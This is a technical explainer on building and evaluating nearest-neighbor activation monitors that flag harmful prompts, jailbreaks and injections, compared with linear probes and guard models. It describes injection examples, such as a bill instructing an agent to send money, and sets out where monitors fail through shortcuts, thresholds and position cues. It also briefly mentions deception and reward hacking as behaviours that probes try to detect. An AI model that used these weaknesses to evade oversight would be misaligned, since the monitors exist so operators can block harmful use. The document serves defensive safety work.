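# Nearest-neighbor monitors on model activations: building them, testing them and comparing them with probes and guard models

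## What a nearest-neighbor activation monitor does

A nearest-neighbor activation monitor checks inputs to a language model by comparing the model's internal state on each input with stored states from labelled examples, some harmful and some harmless. If most of the closest stored states come from harmful examples, the monitor flags the input, and whoever runs the model can block the request, send it to a slower check or log it for a person to read. The monitor's builder doesn't have to train a classifier and can change what the monitor catches by changing the examples.

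### From tokens to activations

Most of today's chat models are transformers, neural networks that process text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and whatever the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this path through the layers the residual stream. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested a nearest-neighbor monitor on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with published weights that has 32 layers and vectors of 2,560 entries.

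Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can include information from the noun it refers to. The feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains both parts in detail. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, though many papers call it a "hidden state" or "representation". Qwen3.5-4B produces 640 activations for a 20-token prompt, and a monitor usually needs only a few of them.

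Monitor builders usually read the vector at the last token position. Attention in these models lets a token's vector draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) makes this point when explaining where to look for a hidden trigger. The model also predicts its next token from this position.

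### Why harmful requests can lie apart

An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space, where two prompts can lie near each other or far apart. The model computes its next token from the last token's vector, and a model with refusal training will answer a request for a bomb recipe differently from a request for a bread recipe. The vectors for these two requests must therefore differ by the late layers, although nothing in the architecture forces harmful prompts into a region of their own.

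In two studies, harmful and harmless prompts were easier to tell apart in later layers than in early ones. *NeuroBreak* (2025), a study of how jailbreaks work inside models, fitted a simple classifier to the activations at each layer. Its accuracy at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones rose from 76% in the shallow layers to 93% in later ones. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) found the direction that best separates the two kinds of prompt at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then measured how closely each prompt's activation lines up with it, on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores for harmful prompts stayed near zero for roughly the first eight layers, climbed through the middle of the network and finished at about 0.4 or higher. Scores for harmless prompts stayed flat or fluctuated. Three other models of similar size showed the same pattern. The usual explanation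 is that early layers mostly process a request's surface form, and a representation of its purpose develops in later layers.

Some of the gap between activations for harmful and harmless requests may reflect refusal more than harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a distinct direction for each. According to the paper's summary, activations at the last token of the user's instruction group by harmfulness. A few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn, they group by whether the model is going to refuse. A monitor that reads the later position could therefore miss a harmful request that the model is about to accept, because its activations sit among those of harmless requests.

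Topic may also account for some of the gap. A request for a bomb recipe differs from a request for a bread recipe in topic as well as harm. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, paired harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same topic. Classifiers that had separated broad collections almost perfectly gave the two groups overlapping scores. The study tested trained classifiers, but nearest-neighbor monitors use the same sort of activations, so it is reasonable to expect the same problem in them until a test shows otherwise.

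### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose a user asks the monitored model, "How can I read my partner's messages without them knowing?" The monitor's builder has already run 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts through the model and saved each prompt's last-token activation from a middle layer, labelled harmful or harmless. These 100 labelled vectors are the reference bank.

The monitored model reads the new prompt in one forward pass, a single run through all its layers, before it writes any reply. The monitor copies the last-token activation from the same middle layer; call it q. It then computes the distance from q to every stored vector z. A common choice is cosine distance, which ignores the length of the vectors and compares only their directions:

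d = 1 − (q · z) / (‖q‖ ‖z‖)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they stand at right angles. The monitor sorts the 100 distances and keeps the k smallest. Take k = 3, and say that the nearest examples are a harmful request about putting spyware on a phone, a harmful request about secretly tracking a car, and a harmless question about parental controls. The simplest kNN score is the share of harmful examples among the neighbors:

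s = (number of harmful neighbors) / k

Here s is 2/3, which is above the builder's threshold of 0.5, so the monitor flags the prompt. SALLIE, a monitor for text and images (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026), follows the same steps at a range of layers and averages the scores.

The model computes its activations anyway, so the monitor adds only 100 vector comparisons, which take far less computation than a forward pass through billions of parameters. This saving disappears if the monitor needs its own forward pass, for example because it runs on a different model from the one that answers the user. The operator also needs access to the activations, which customers who use a model through a commercial interface normally don't have.

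An operator who disagrees with a flag can also read the three neighbors, perhaps notice that the bank has no harmless examples about couples and phones, and add a few.

### Where the method comes from

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, applied the idea to image classifiers. For each test image, they found the nearest training images at every layer and gave the classifier's answer a "credibility" score based on how well it agreed with those neighbors' labels. They also argued that the neighbors can explain the answer in a way people understand. Other vision researchers used distance to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning images unlike those the system was trained on. *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) gives two examples of this approach, nearest neighbors and Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for how the data spread in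 each direction. It argues that plain nearest neighbors miss inputs that are only slightly unfamiliar.

Versions for language models appeared in 2025. That February, *Do LLMs Understand the Safety of Their Inputs?* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) proposed moderating prompts by their closeness to safe and unsafe prototypes in activation space. In July 2026, *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented a nearest-neighbor detector for models that take images as well as text. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026), published the same month, describes its method as a guardrail that needs no training. The literature is very young, and the models in it are mostly small. Ronchetti's audit of kNNGuard used two 4B models, and SALLIE's models had about two to four billion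 parameters.

### The alternatives

A linear probe reads the same activations but doesn't need to keep the labelled examples after training. Training finds a weight for each coordinate and an offset b, and the probe scores an input x by the weighted sum w · x + b, usually mapped to the range from 0 to 1. Its boundary between harmful and harmless is flat, whereas a nearest-neighbor boundary can bend around clusters. Probes need about as little compute as any of these monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed Google's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in its Gemini models. Linear probes were the baseline in that work, and more elaborate designs got better results.

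A guard model is a separate language model, fine-tuned to classify a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. Ronchetti gives a typical size of 7 to 12 billion parameters and lists Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian as current examples. A guard model works on text, so it can protect a model whose internals are inaccessible. However, it adds a second model that must run on every request, and changing the policy requires collecting new data and fine-tuning again.

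An LLM judge is a general language model given written instructions for the same job. Kramár and colleagues append the user's input to a fixed detection prompt, run the judge and parse its verdict. Changing the policy only requires editing the instructions. But judging every interaction with a model about as capable as the monitored one can double the cost of the service, which is a large part of why people monitor activations instead.

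### What the monitor is supposed to detect

Papers in this area use "unsafe" and "malicious" to mean several different things, and a monitor that detects one of them well may be useless for another.

A nearest-neighbor activation monitor can at best recognize a harmful request. Strictly, it can't detect harmful intent, which is the target people usually have in mind. Schwarz treats the correct label for a request as depending on its text, the intent behind it and its context, including whether the person has authorization. But the activations depend only on the input. If a burglar and a locksmith type the same sentence, the model will compute the same activations for both.

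A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse, for example by presenting the request as a scene in a play. *JBShield* (2025) scores the harmful request and the framing separately, and calls an input a jailbreak only if both scores pass their thresholds. The distinction matters for testing because a direct request for a nerve agent is harmful but isn't a jailbreak, and many people ask for role-play that involves nothing harmful.

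A prompt injection is text in the model's input that is meant to replace the instructions of the user or developer. For example, a web page that an assistant is summarizing might contain an instruction to forward the user's email. That instruction is ordinary when the user gives it, so a bank of weapons and malware requests may contain nothing close to it. Azov and colleagues put injections and jailbreaks in their bank as a single malicious class.

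An input is unfamiliar if it is unlike the examples used to build or tune the monitor. It may be an attack or a harmless question in a language missing from those examples. Hua and colleagues criticize detectors that model only harmless inputs and treat everything else as suspect, because these detectors tend to mistake new harmless inputs for malicious ones.

A model may also behave badly after a harmless prompt, for example by deceiving its user or cheating on a task to get a better score (reward hacking). Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, list trained probes for both behaviors. The nearest-neighbor studies mostly test for other things. kNNGuard classifies prompts, and SALLIE reaches its decision before the model generates any text. Ronchetti's monitor checks whether an answer agrees with a source passage, but the answers come from an existing dataset,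 not from the monitored model. Much of the work on probes has the same limit. Kramár and colleagues state that they study only inputs. Even for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes the probe's purpose as flagging a malicious request before the agent acts.

Calling such a monitor a "behavior monitor" is therefore often an overstatement. It is technically possible to monitor what a model writes. Mallagundla and Patel explain that a model computes a token's activation the same way whether it is reading the token or has just generated it, and the topic classifiers they trained on finished text also worked on text the model was producing. But topic is much easier to label than deception, and a low error rate on harmful prompts is no evidence that a monitor detects deception. Any claim about behavior also needs a comparison with what an observer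 could have predicted from the visible record. In its tests of agent monitors, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) compares activations with predictors that use only the visible text.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the example monitor, with k = 3, scores 1,000 test prompts, of which 100 are harmful. The counts below are invented.

| Harmful neighbors among the nearest 3 | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
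|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 9 |
| 2 | 20 | 36 |
| 1 | 15 | 135 |
| 0 | 5 | 720 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor flags the top two rows, which contain 80 harmful prompts and 45 harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful prompts it catches, 80/100 or 0.80. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share it misses, 0.20. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts it flags, 45/900 or 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, 80/125 or 0.64. Many papers combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here F1 is 0.71.

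Precision and F1 depend on how common harmful prompts are in the test set. If only 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% FPR raises 80 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so its precision is below 2%. Harmful prompts are rarely this scarce in published test sets (SALLIE's has about 1,550 malicious inputs and 1,000 harmless ones), so FPR is usually a better guide to how burdensome false alarms would be in deployment.

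AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half, and 0.5 is chance. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in 84,802.5 of them, counting each tie as half, so the AUROC is 0.94. If the builder requires all three neighbors to be harmful, recall drops to 0.60 and the FPR to 0.01, but the AUROC stays the same. A high AUROC means that some threshold may work well, but the builder still has to find it, and it may not hold on other data. One of Schwarz's classifiers, on a version of Llama 3.1 8B, had an AUROC above 0.99 on broad test data, but its threshold flagged 69 of 70 harmless requests that shared a topic with harmful ones.

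## Building the reference bank: examples, layers and token positions

Activations from different models aren't comparable, and even their lengths can differ. Gemma-3-4b-it produces vectors with 2,560 entries, while Phi-3.5-vision produces vectors with 3,072. So the builder has to pick a model before storing any activations, and if they replace it later, they have to run every example through the new one.

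### The monitored model or a separate encoder

The obvious model to take activations from is the monitored model, since it computes them anyway. Hua and colleagues also expect it to give the best signal, because its activations may reflect its own safety training. In their test, the same plain nearest-neighbor score reached an AUROC of 0.96 on activations from LLaVA, a chat model that accepts images, and 0.89 on vectors from FLAVA, a general-purpose encoder for images and text. But FLAVA isn't a chat model, so this doesn't show that a model's own activations work better than those of another chat model.

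How well the monitor works can depend heavily on which chat model's activations it reads. Azov and colleagues ran SALLIE's examples through three models and tuned the monitor for each. F1 was 0.87 with Phi-3.5, 0.84 with Gemma-3 and 0.52 with SmolVLM2. On one set of 140 injections hidden in images, the monitor caught all of them with Phi-3.5 and none with Gemma-3. An operator whose deployed model resembles SmolVLM2 might get better results by reading a second model's activations. Azov and colleagues suggest putting a second model in front of models that customers can reach only through a commercial interface, but they didn't test this.

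kNNGuard uses an off-the-shelf language model purely as an encoder, a device for turning prompts into vectors. The operator can put a system prompt, a standing instruction, before every input. In Ronchetti's account, this prompt instructs the model to classify allowed inputs as on-topic and rejected ones as off-topic. The model never writes its answer. But it would predict that answer from the last token's activation, so the monitor is probably picking up something close to an LLM judge's verdict before the judge has written it.

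Some detection tasks seem to need activations from a prompted model. Ronchetti used activations to detect answers that a source passage doesn't support. On short inputs, they gave an AUROC of about 0.99, while vectors from a small sentence encoder stayed near chance. Ronchetti attributes the gap to the language model comparing answer and passage as it processes the verification prompt, which a static text embedding can't do. Abdelfattah and colleagues report that safe and unsafe examples formed clearer groups in activations taken under a system prompt than in sentence embeddings, by up to 89% on a standard measure of clustering. That comparison changes both the encoder and the prompt, so it doesn't isolate the prompt's effect.

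A classifying prompt requires a separate forward pass because it changes the activations. The monitor therefore can't reuse the ones the deployed model computes while answering the user, even if both jobs run on the same model. Abdelfattah and colleagues measured about 47 milliseconds per prompt.

### How many examples

The two best-documented monitors differ in size by a factor of more than 600.

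| | kNNGuard | SALLIE |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless examples | 50 | about 45,000 |
| Harmful examples | 50 | about 20,000 |
| Layers used | 9 | 6 to 17 |
| Neighbors consulted (k) | 13 | 3 to 11 |
| Stored vectors | about 9 MB | 3.3 to 10.7 GB |

The 9 MB is calculated for a model with 2,560-entry vectors (100 examples × 9 layers × 2,560 entries × 4 bytes). SALLIE's storage can be calculated the same way, and its search time also grows with the size of the bank. Without compression, searching the bank for an image input took about one second on Gemma-3, several times as long as the model's forward pass on a 1,000-token text.

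Computing the activations takes little time for either a small or a large bank. Abdelfattah and colleagues built a bank of 100 examples in 8 seconds and one of 13,854 prompts in about 7 minutes, while fine-tuning the same model took 7 hours. They still recommend the smaller bank. Labelling takes more work, since one person can carefully review 100 examples in an afternoon but not 65,000. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) also lists low data needs as an advantage of its method, which compares inputs with a few summary vectors, but this is a conceptual ranking rather than a measurement.

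Adding more examples of a kind the bank already covers helps little. In a space with d independent directions, the distance to the nearest of n random points shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d). If activations effectively vary in 20 directions, going from 100 examples to 64,000 brings the nearest one only about 28% closer. Adding an example of a new kind can help far more, because inputs of that kind previously had no relevant neighbor.

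SALLIE's large bank covers ordinary instructions, visual questions, jailbreaks and injections, in text and in images. About half of its harmful examples are textual injections from a single source, and less than a tenth are textual jailbreaks. The number of examples in a category was evidently a poor guide to how well the monitor would detect it. In testing on Phi-3.5, the monitor missed 39% of textual jailbreaks. It missed 32% of textual injections despite having 10,000 examples of them, but caught every visual attack with fewer examples.

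The bank's size limits the choice of k. Hua and colleagues measure the distance to the 50th-nearest harmful example so that a few odd examples can't determine the score, but in a bank with only 50 harmful examples, the 50th-nearest is the farthest. The proportion of harmful examples matters too. If the activations carried no information about harm, about 31% of an input's neighbors in SALLIE's bank would be harmful, compared with half in kNNGuard's.

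### Matched negatives

Harmful examples are easy to find in public attack collections, but harmless ones are harder to choose. The best evidence on how to choose harmless examples comes from Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. They trained linear probes on six open models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, to detect injections in the material an agent reads through its tools, such as emails and files. The data came from about 23,000 agent runs per model in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office work, Slack and travel booking.

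The positive examples for such a probe are usually moments when the agent has just read injected text, and the negatives are other moments from the same attacked runs. The two groups therefore also differ in where they fall in the conversation and in the length of the tool output, which the injected text increases. To test how well these differences alone separate the groups, Kale and Vishwanath fitted a classifier to only seven numbers, four describing position in the conversation and three describing text lengths. Its AUROC was 0.96–0.98 in applications that appeared in training and 0.91–0.96 in new ones, almost as good as the probes' 0.97–1.00. The four position numbers alone gave 0.80–0.86.

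A high score on this test is therefore not evidence that a probe detects injections. To find out what the probes responded to, Kale and Vishwanath built several variants of each attacked moment. In one such moment, the agent opens a bill containing a formatted message that tells it to send money to a stranger. The "clean twin" is the same moment in the task without the message. The "look-alike" keeps the message's formatting but replaces the request with harmless news about a rescheduled meeting. A third harmless variant contains an ordinary instruction to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop. A plain-text attack keeps the malicious request but removes the formatting.

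They then trained a new classifier, still linear, with clean twins and look-alikes among its negatives. They also added every other moment from the clean runs and some plain-text attacks. These are the median shares flagged at a threshold of 0.5, in applications seen during training:

| | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 59% | 17% |
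| Look-alikes | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| Plain-text attacks | 98% | 97% | 96% |

The fall from 80% to 17% includes a change of classifier. Changing the data alone accounts for the fall from 59% to 17%, which is still large and came with almost no loss in plain-text attacks caught. At this threshold, the standard probe would send about 315,000 of every million tool outputs to a slower second check, compared with 74,000 when matched negatives were used.

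The kind of harmless examples added mattered more than the number. With the layer held fixed, adding the twins cut the share of twins flagged from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation cut it only to 45%. Adding look-alikes fixed most of the formatting problem but left 37% of twins flagged, so the classifier needed both twins and look-alikes.

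The improved classifier also generalized less well than the table suggests. All the look-alikes in its training data used one attack format, and when Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other formats, it flagged 49% of them. In new applications it flagged only 6% of twins, but it caught 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe. AgentDojo also uses the same attacker account throughout an application, so some detection in familiar applications may come from recognizing the account number.

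### Applying the lesson to a bank

Kale and Vishwanath tested linear classifiers, but their warning about testing applies fully to nearest-neighbor monitors, because a test that can be passed using only position and length is uninformative about any monitor. It is less certain that matched negatives fix a reference bank. A probe can respond to them by giving position a weight of zero, but a nearest-neighbor monitor has no such weights, so if position changes many coordinates of the activation, it changes every distance.

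There is still a good geometric reason to expect pairs to help. Let a be the stored activation of an attack, t that of its clean twin, and v = a − t the difference between them. For a new activation q,

‖q − a‖² − ‖q − t‖² = ‖v‖² − 2(q − t) · v

Each pair therefore works like a linear classifier along v, with q closer to the twin whenever (q − t) · v is less than half of ‖v‖². Any difference between q and the pair that is perpendicular to v, such as one caused by a different position in the conversation, adds the same amount to both squared distances and cancels when they are compared.

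Suppose injections shift the activation by the same vector v in every conversation, and conversations differ only at right angles to v. Then a harmless input is closer to each attack's harmless twin than to the attack itself. If an attack is among the input's k nearest neighbors, its twin is too, so attacks can never be the majority. In a bank without twins, most of the same input's nearest neighbors could easily be attacks, just because they happened at the same stage of a conversation.

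Real injections won't all shift activations by the same v, so the 17% doesn't predict how a nearest-neighbor monitor will perform. The builder can check the assumption by computing v for a few dozen pairs and measuring how closely the differences align. In the same study, a text-only filter that counted words and word pairs flagged 81% of look-alikes before the change of data and 4% after. The benefit therefore isn't limited to activations, although that filter was also a linear classifier.

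For a bank of general harmful requests, the equivalent of a clean twin is a harmless request on the same topic in nearly the same words. Hua and colleagues use a published set of such pairs, SGXSTest, to choose layers. In one pair, the first prompt asks about "sniping" a bargain on a shopping site and the second asks about sniping a person there. Such pairs would also be a sensible start for a bank, if the builder keeps some back for testing.

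### Wrong labels and near-duplicates

A mislabelled example in the bank strongly affects the scores of nearby inputs and has no effect on most others, while one in a probe's training set slightly shifts the weights used for every input. With k = 3 and equal votes, one mislabelled neighbor moves the score by a third, which is enough to reverse a decision. With k = 13, it moves the score by about 0.08. An operator who inspects the neighbors behind a bad decision can easily find the mislabelled example and delete it.

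Near-duplicates in the reference bank can cast several votes while providing only one example's worth of evidence. If the bank holds five copies of one jailbreak template with different requests pasted in, a harmless prompt that resembles the template may have all five as its nearest neighbors and score 1.0 with k = 5. Removing the duplicates, or adding harmless prompts that use the same template, partly corrects this.

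Paired examples can make the bank unbalanced. In Kale and Vishwanath's training data for familiar applications, 445 to 584 attacks shared only 111 to 139 distinct harmless twins, or about four attacks per twin. If a bank stored each twin once, it would contain clusters of one harmless example and four harmful ones. With k = 5, a harmless input near such a cluster could score 0.8 even if its closest neighbor was harmless. Storing each twin four times would balance the vote. For the probes, repeating each twin once per attack cut flags on twins from 30% to 22%. In a bank, however, repeated vectors fill the neighbor list without adding information, so it is better to store one attack per twin or record several clean runs.

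Duplicates shared between the bank and the test set are worse because they inflate the results. The nearest neighbor of a copied test prompt is its copy in the bank, which is at a distance of almost zero and has the right label. Ronchetti dropped every test prompt that matched a bank prompt exactly or shared its first 200 characters. The hallucination data, where many questions share a passage, had a stricter rule that no test example could share a passage or a question with the bank. A check on opening characters misses paraphrases and attacks that share a template but begin differently. It is safer to split the data by source, template or passage before choosing any examples.

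### Which token to read

SALLIE, kNNGuard and Hua and colleagues' detector all use the activation vector at the last input token. The main alternative is mean pooling, which averages the vectors of all tokens. When Azov and colleagues compared the two on text, mean pooling raised the false positive rate from 6% to 86% with Gemma-3 and from 0.5% to 83% with Phi-3.5, and they call it unusable for text. But each rate was measured at a single threshold, so mean pooling may have ranked the prompts fairly well and failed because the threshold didn't transfer to the test data.

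For images, mean pooling did worse than the last token with Phi-3.5 but slightly better with Gemma-3, where F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.86. It also caught about three quarters of the 140 injections that the last-token version had missed completely. Hua and colleagues found that the last token worked better than both mean pooling and an aggregate of the last five tokens. They argue that averaging dilutes a signal present in only a few tokens.

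In a chat model, "the last token" can mean the end of the user's text or the end of the markers that follow it. Results from Zhao, Huang and colleagues suggest that the choice matters. Kale and Vishwanath read the final token of the marker that opens the reply, and aligned this position across their six models. Bank examples and new inputs must use the same token position and chat format.

A single vector may also be too little to represent a long document. Ronchetti tried reading the activation at every 256th token, scoring each one against the bank and averaging the two highest scores. This needs no second run, because the model already computes these activations in its forward pass. On harmful prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, with a bank of similarly long examples, AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.83. On unsupported answers, AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.56. In that task the answer comes at the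 end of the input, so the earlier readings come before the text the monitor is supposed to check.

Reading activations even later, while the model writes its reply, may give a clearer signal. Liu, Liu and colleagues report in *TrajGuard* that activations during a jailbroken reply move gradually toward high-risk regions and separate more reliably than those of the prompt. But a monitor that relies on these activations can't act until the model has begun its answer.

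### Which layers to use

Builders have several ways to measure how well each layer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Hua and colleagues combine three, all computed on their matched pairs. The margin is the width of the widest gap that a flat boundary can leave between the classes. The silhouette score compares a, an example's average distance to its own class, with b, its average distance to the other class:

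s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

It approaches 1 when the classes form tight groups that are far apart, and falls below 0 for an example that lies closer to the other class. The third measure divides the distance between the class averages by the typical spread within a class. By these measures, the classes were best separated at layers 14 to 16 in LLaVA, around the middle of the network, and at layers 20 to 22 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

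kNNGuard doesn't pick one layer. It takes nine evenly spaced ones and weights them by the Fisher ratio, J = B / W, where B is the squared distance between the class averages and W is the sum of the two classes' average squared distances from their own averages. Each layer's weight is proportional to e^J. This is a gentle weighting. After kNNGuard's rescaling, and with equally large classes, a layer where class membership explains a fraction f of the total variance has J = 2f / (1 − f). A layer with f = 20% thus gets only about a third more weight than one with f = 10%. Poor layers keep nearly full votes, so the builder should look at J and drop the worst.

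SALLIE averages over a range of consecutive layers, chosen to minimize misses on validation data while keeping the FPR at or below 0.1%. The best range varied by model and input type. For text, it was the first half of the network on Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5 but the second half on SmolVLM2. For images, it was the second half on Gemma-3. The early ranges are odd, because Mohammad and Bayazıt found almost no trace of harmfulness in the first eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B. SALLIE's harmful and harmless examples come largely from different public datasets, so early layers may separate them by style or format.

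Choosing a layer on validation data can go wrong. As a baseline, Azov and colleagues reproduced PIShield, a trained injection detector, and chose its layer by a similar rule on the same validation data. The rule selected layer 1, and on the test data the detector flagged essentially every harmless input. Ordinary validation data can also fail to distinguish between layers. Kale and Vishwanath broke ties in favor of the middle layer because most of their probes scored near 1.0 at most depths. In new applications, the middle layer was best for three models and fell short of the best by 0.04 to 0.08 AUROC for the others. Matched pairs are a better basis for the choice, because topic and format can't produce the separation. Hua and colleagues report that their measures found much the same layers with noisier, unpaired data, which is reassuring for builders who have few pairs.

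### Standardization and the problem of many dimensions

Coordinates of an activation can differ widely in scale. If one varies by hundreds and the rest by about 1, that coordinate alone will largely decide which examples are nearest. Standardization prevents this. For each coordinate, kNNGuard subtracts the bank's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

h′ = (h − μ) / σ

The monitor standardizes every new input with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, computed from the reference bank. Subtracting the mean also matters for cosine distance, because a large component common to all activations would otherwise make every pair look similar. Because μ and σ depend on the bank, adding examples changes the standardized positions of all the others, and mixing very different inputs can make the classes harder to separate, as Ronchetti found with prompts of mixed length.

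Standardization also gives useless coordinates the same weight as useful ones, which is a serious weakness when there are thousands of coordinates. Suppose 2,560 coordinates vary independently with variance 1, and harm shifts the activation by 4 along a single direction. A linear probe that finds this direction and puts its boundary halfway between the classes will misclassify about 2% of each class. For a nearest-neighbor monitor, the shift adds 4² = 16 to the average squared distance between a harmful and a harmless activation. But the squared distances from one input to the bank average about 5,120, and they vary for reasons unrelated to harm with a standard deviation of about 124, roughly eight times the 16 that harm adds.

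If the coordinates of real activations were independent, almost every cosine distance would lie within 0.06 of 1, and the method wouldn't work. Real activations have far more structure. On short hallucination inputs with Qwen3.5-4B, Ronchetti measured an average distance of 0.71 to the 13 nearest examples. That distance corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so even the nearest examples weren't very close, but AUROC on these inputs was still 0.995.

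Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the number of dimensions without using labels. It finds the directions in which the bank varies most and keeps only the coordinates along them. Compressing Gemma-3's image vectors to 64 entries shrank that part of SALLIE's bank from 10.4 GB to about 0.3 GB and cut the search time from one second to under 50 milliseconds, with nearly the same validation results. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) found that a simple PCA projection improved several detectors of unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers.

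However, the directions of greatest variation may be unrelated to harm. In SALLIE's bank, one of the strongest was the difference between text and images. On all three models, tuning selected PCA with 64, 128 or 512 dimensions for text and no PCA for images. A bank of 100 examples supports at most 99 components, so it can't use a setting of 128.

Hua and colleagues instead train a small neural network to map each activation to 256 numbers. Training minimizes a loss with two parts. The first pulls examples from the same dataset together and pushes examples from different datasets apart, up to a set distance. The second pushes the averages of the harmful and harmless classes apart, also up to a limit, and has about five times the weight. They found that this projection worked better than PCA or no reduction, and that removing either part of the loss made it markedly worse. The dataset term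 carries a risk because it trains the network to represent where an example came from, which is the kind of shortcut that matched negatives are meant to remove.

The projection is also unstable. Hua and colleagues trained about a million parameters on some 2,000 examples and saw high variance between runs, which they expect more data to reduce. Azov and colleagues trained it on a larger set with three random seeds and got F1 scores of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32 on Gemma-3's text inputs. A builder who adopts a learned projection should train it several times and test each version, since one good run is weak evidence that the next will be good.

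## Turning distances into a score

With the bank in place, the monitor can measure how far a new input lies from every stored example, but it still needs a formula that turns those distances into one number. Suppose the two nearest harmful examples and the two nearest harmless ones lie at these distances:

| Label | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.20 | 0.632 |
| Harmless | 0.25 | 0.707 |
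| Harmful | 0.40 | 0.894 |
| Harmless | 0.50 | 1.000 |

### Cosine and Euclidean distance

kNNGuard and SALLIE use cosine distance. Hua and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 and use Euclidean (straight-line) distance. For two vectors u and v of length 1, with cosine distance d = 1 − u · v,

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v) = 2 − 2(1 − d) = 2d

The Euclidean distance is therefore √(2d), which gives the last column of the table. Taking the square root doesn't change the order, so both measures find the same neighbors, and any formula that only counts labels gives the same result with either. Formulas that use the distances themselves give different results, because doubling the cosine distance increases the Euclidean distance by only 41%. If the vectors have different lengths, the relation doesn't hold and the two measures can find different neighbors.

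### The plain vote

Let yᵢ be 1 if stored example i is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. SALLIE averages the harmful share among the k nearest examples over a set L of consecutive layers:

sₗ = (1/k) Σ yᵢ, summed over the k nearest examples at layer l

s = (1/|L|) Σ sₗ, summed over the layers in L

|L| is the number of layers in the set. In the example with k = 3, two of the three nearest examples are harmful, so the layer's score is 0.667. If only one of three were harmful at a second layer, the average would be 0.5.

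At a single layer, a plain vote has only k + 1 possible values, so many inputs tie. With k = 3, if a threshold of two harmful neighbors raises too many alarms, the operator can only move to three, which may miss far too many harmful inputs. *Combining gravitational wave search pipelines to find subthreshold signals in GWTC-5.0* (2026) had the same problem with a nearest-neighbor classifier at k = 19, and left it out of one analysis because tied scores made ranking difficult.

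Averaging over layers makes the scores finer. On Gemma-3, SALLIE scores text with three neighbors at each of 17 layers, which gives 51 votes and 52 possible scores. But these votes carry much less evidence than 51 independent ones. Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the nearest examples will often be the same at adjacent layers.

### The inverse-distance vote

kNNGuard gives closer neighbors more weight. If dᵢ is the cosine distance to example i, the score at layer l is

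sₗ = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/dᵢ, summed over the k nearest examples

With k = 3, the weights in the example are 5, 4 and 2.5. The harmful neighbors account for 7.5 of the total 11.5, so the score is 0.652, slightly below the plain vote because the harmless neighbor is closer than the second harmful one.

kNNGuard then combines the layers, with weights based on the Fisher ratio J, its measure of class separation:

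s = Σ αₗsₗ, with αₗ = exp(Jₗ) / Σ exp(Jⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the layers in use, so the weights αₗ add up to 1. Suppose the layer in the example has J = 0.9, and a second layer has a score of 0.40 and J = 0.2. Since exp(0.9) is 2.46 and exp(0.2) is 1.22, the layers get weights of 0.668 and 0.332. The combined score is 0.668 × 0.652 + 0.332 × 0.40, or about 0.57, compared with 0.53 under equal weights.

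Weighting by distance usually makes little difference. If the 13 nearest examples ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, around the average of 0.71 that Ronchetti measured, the nearest would count only 15% more than the farthest, and the result would be close to an unweighted vote.

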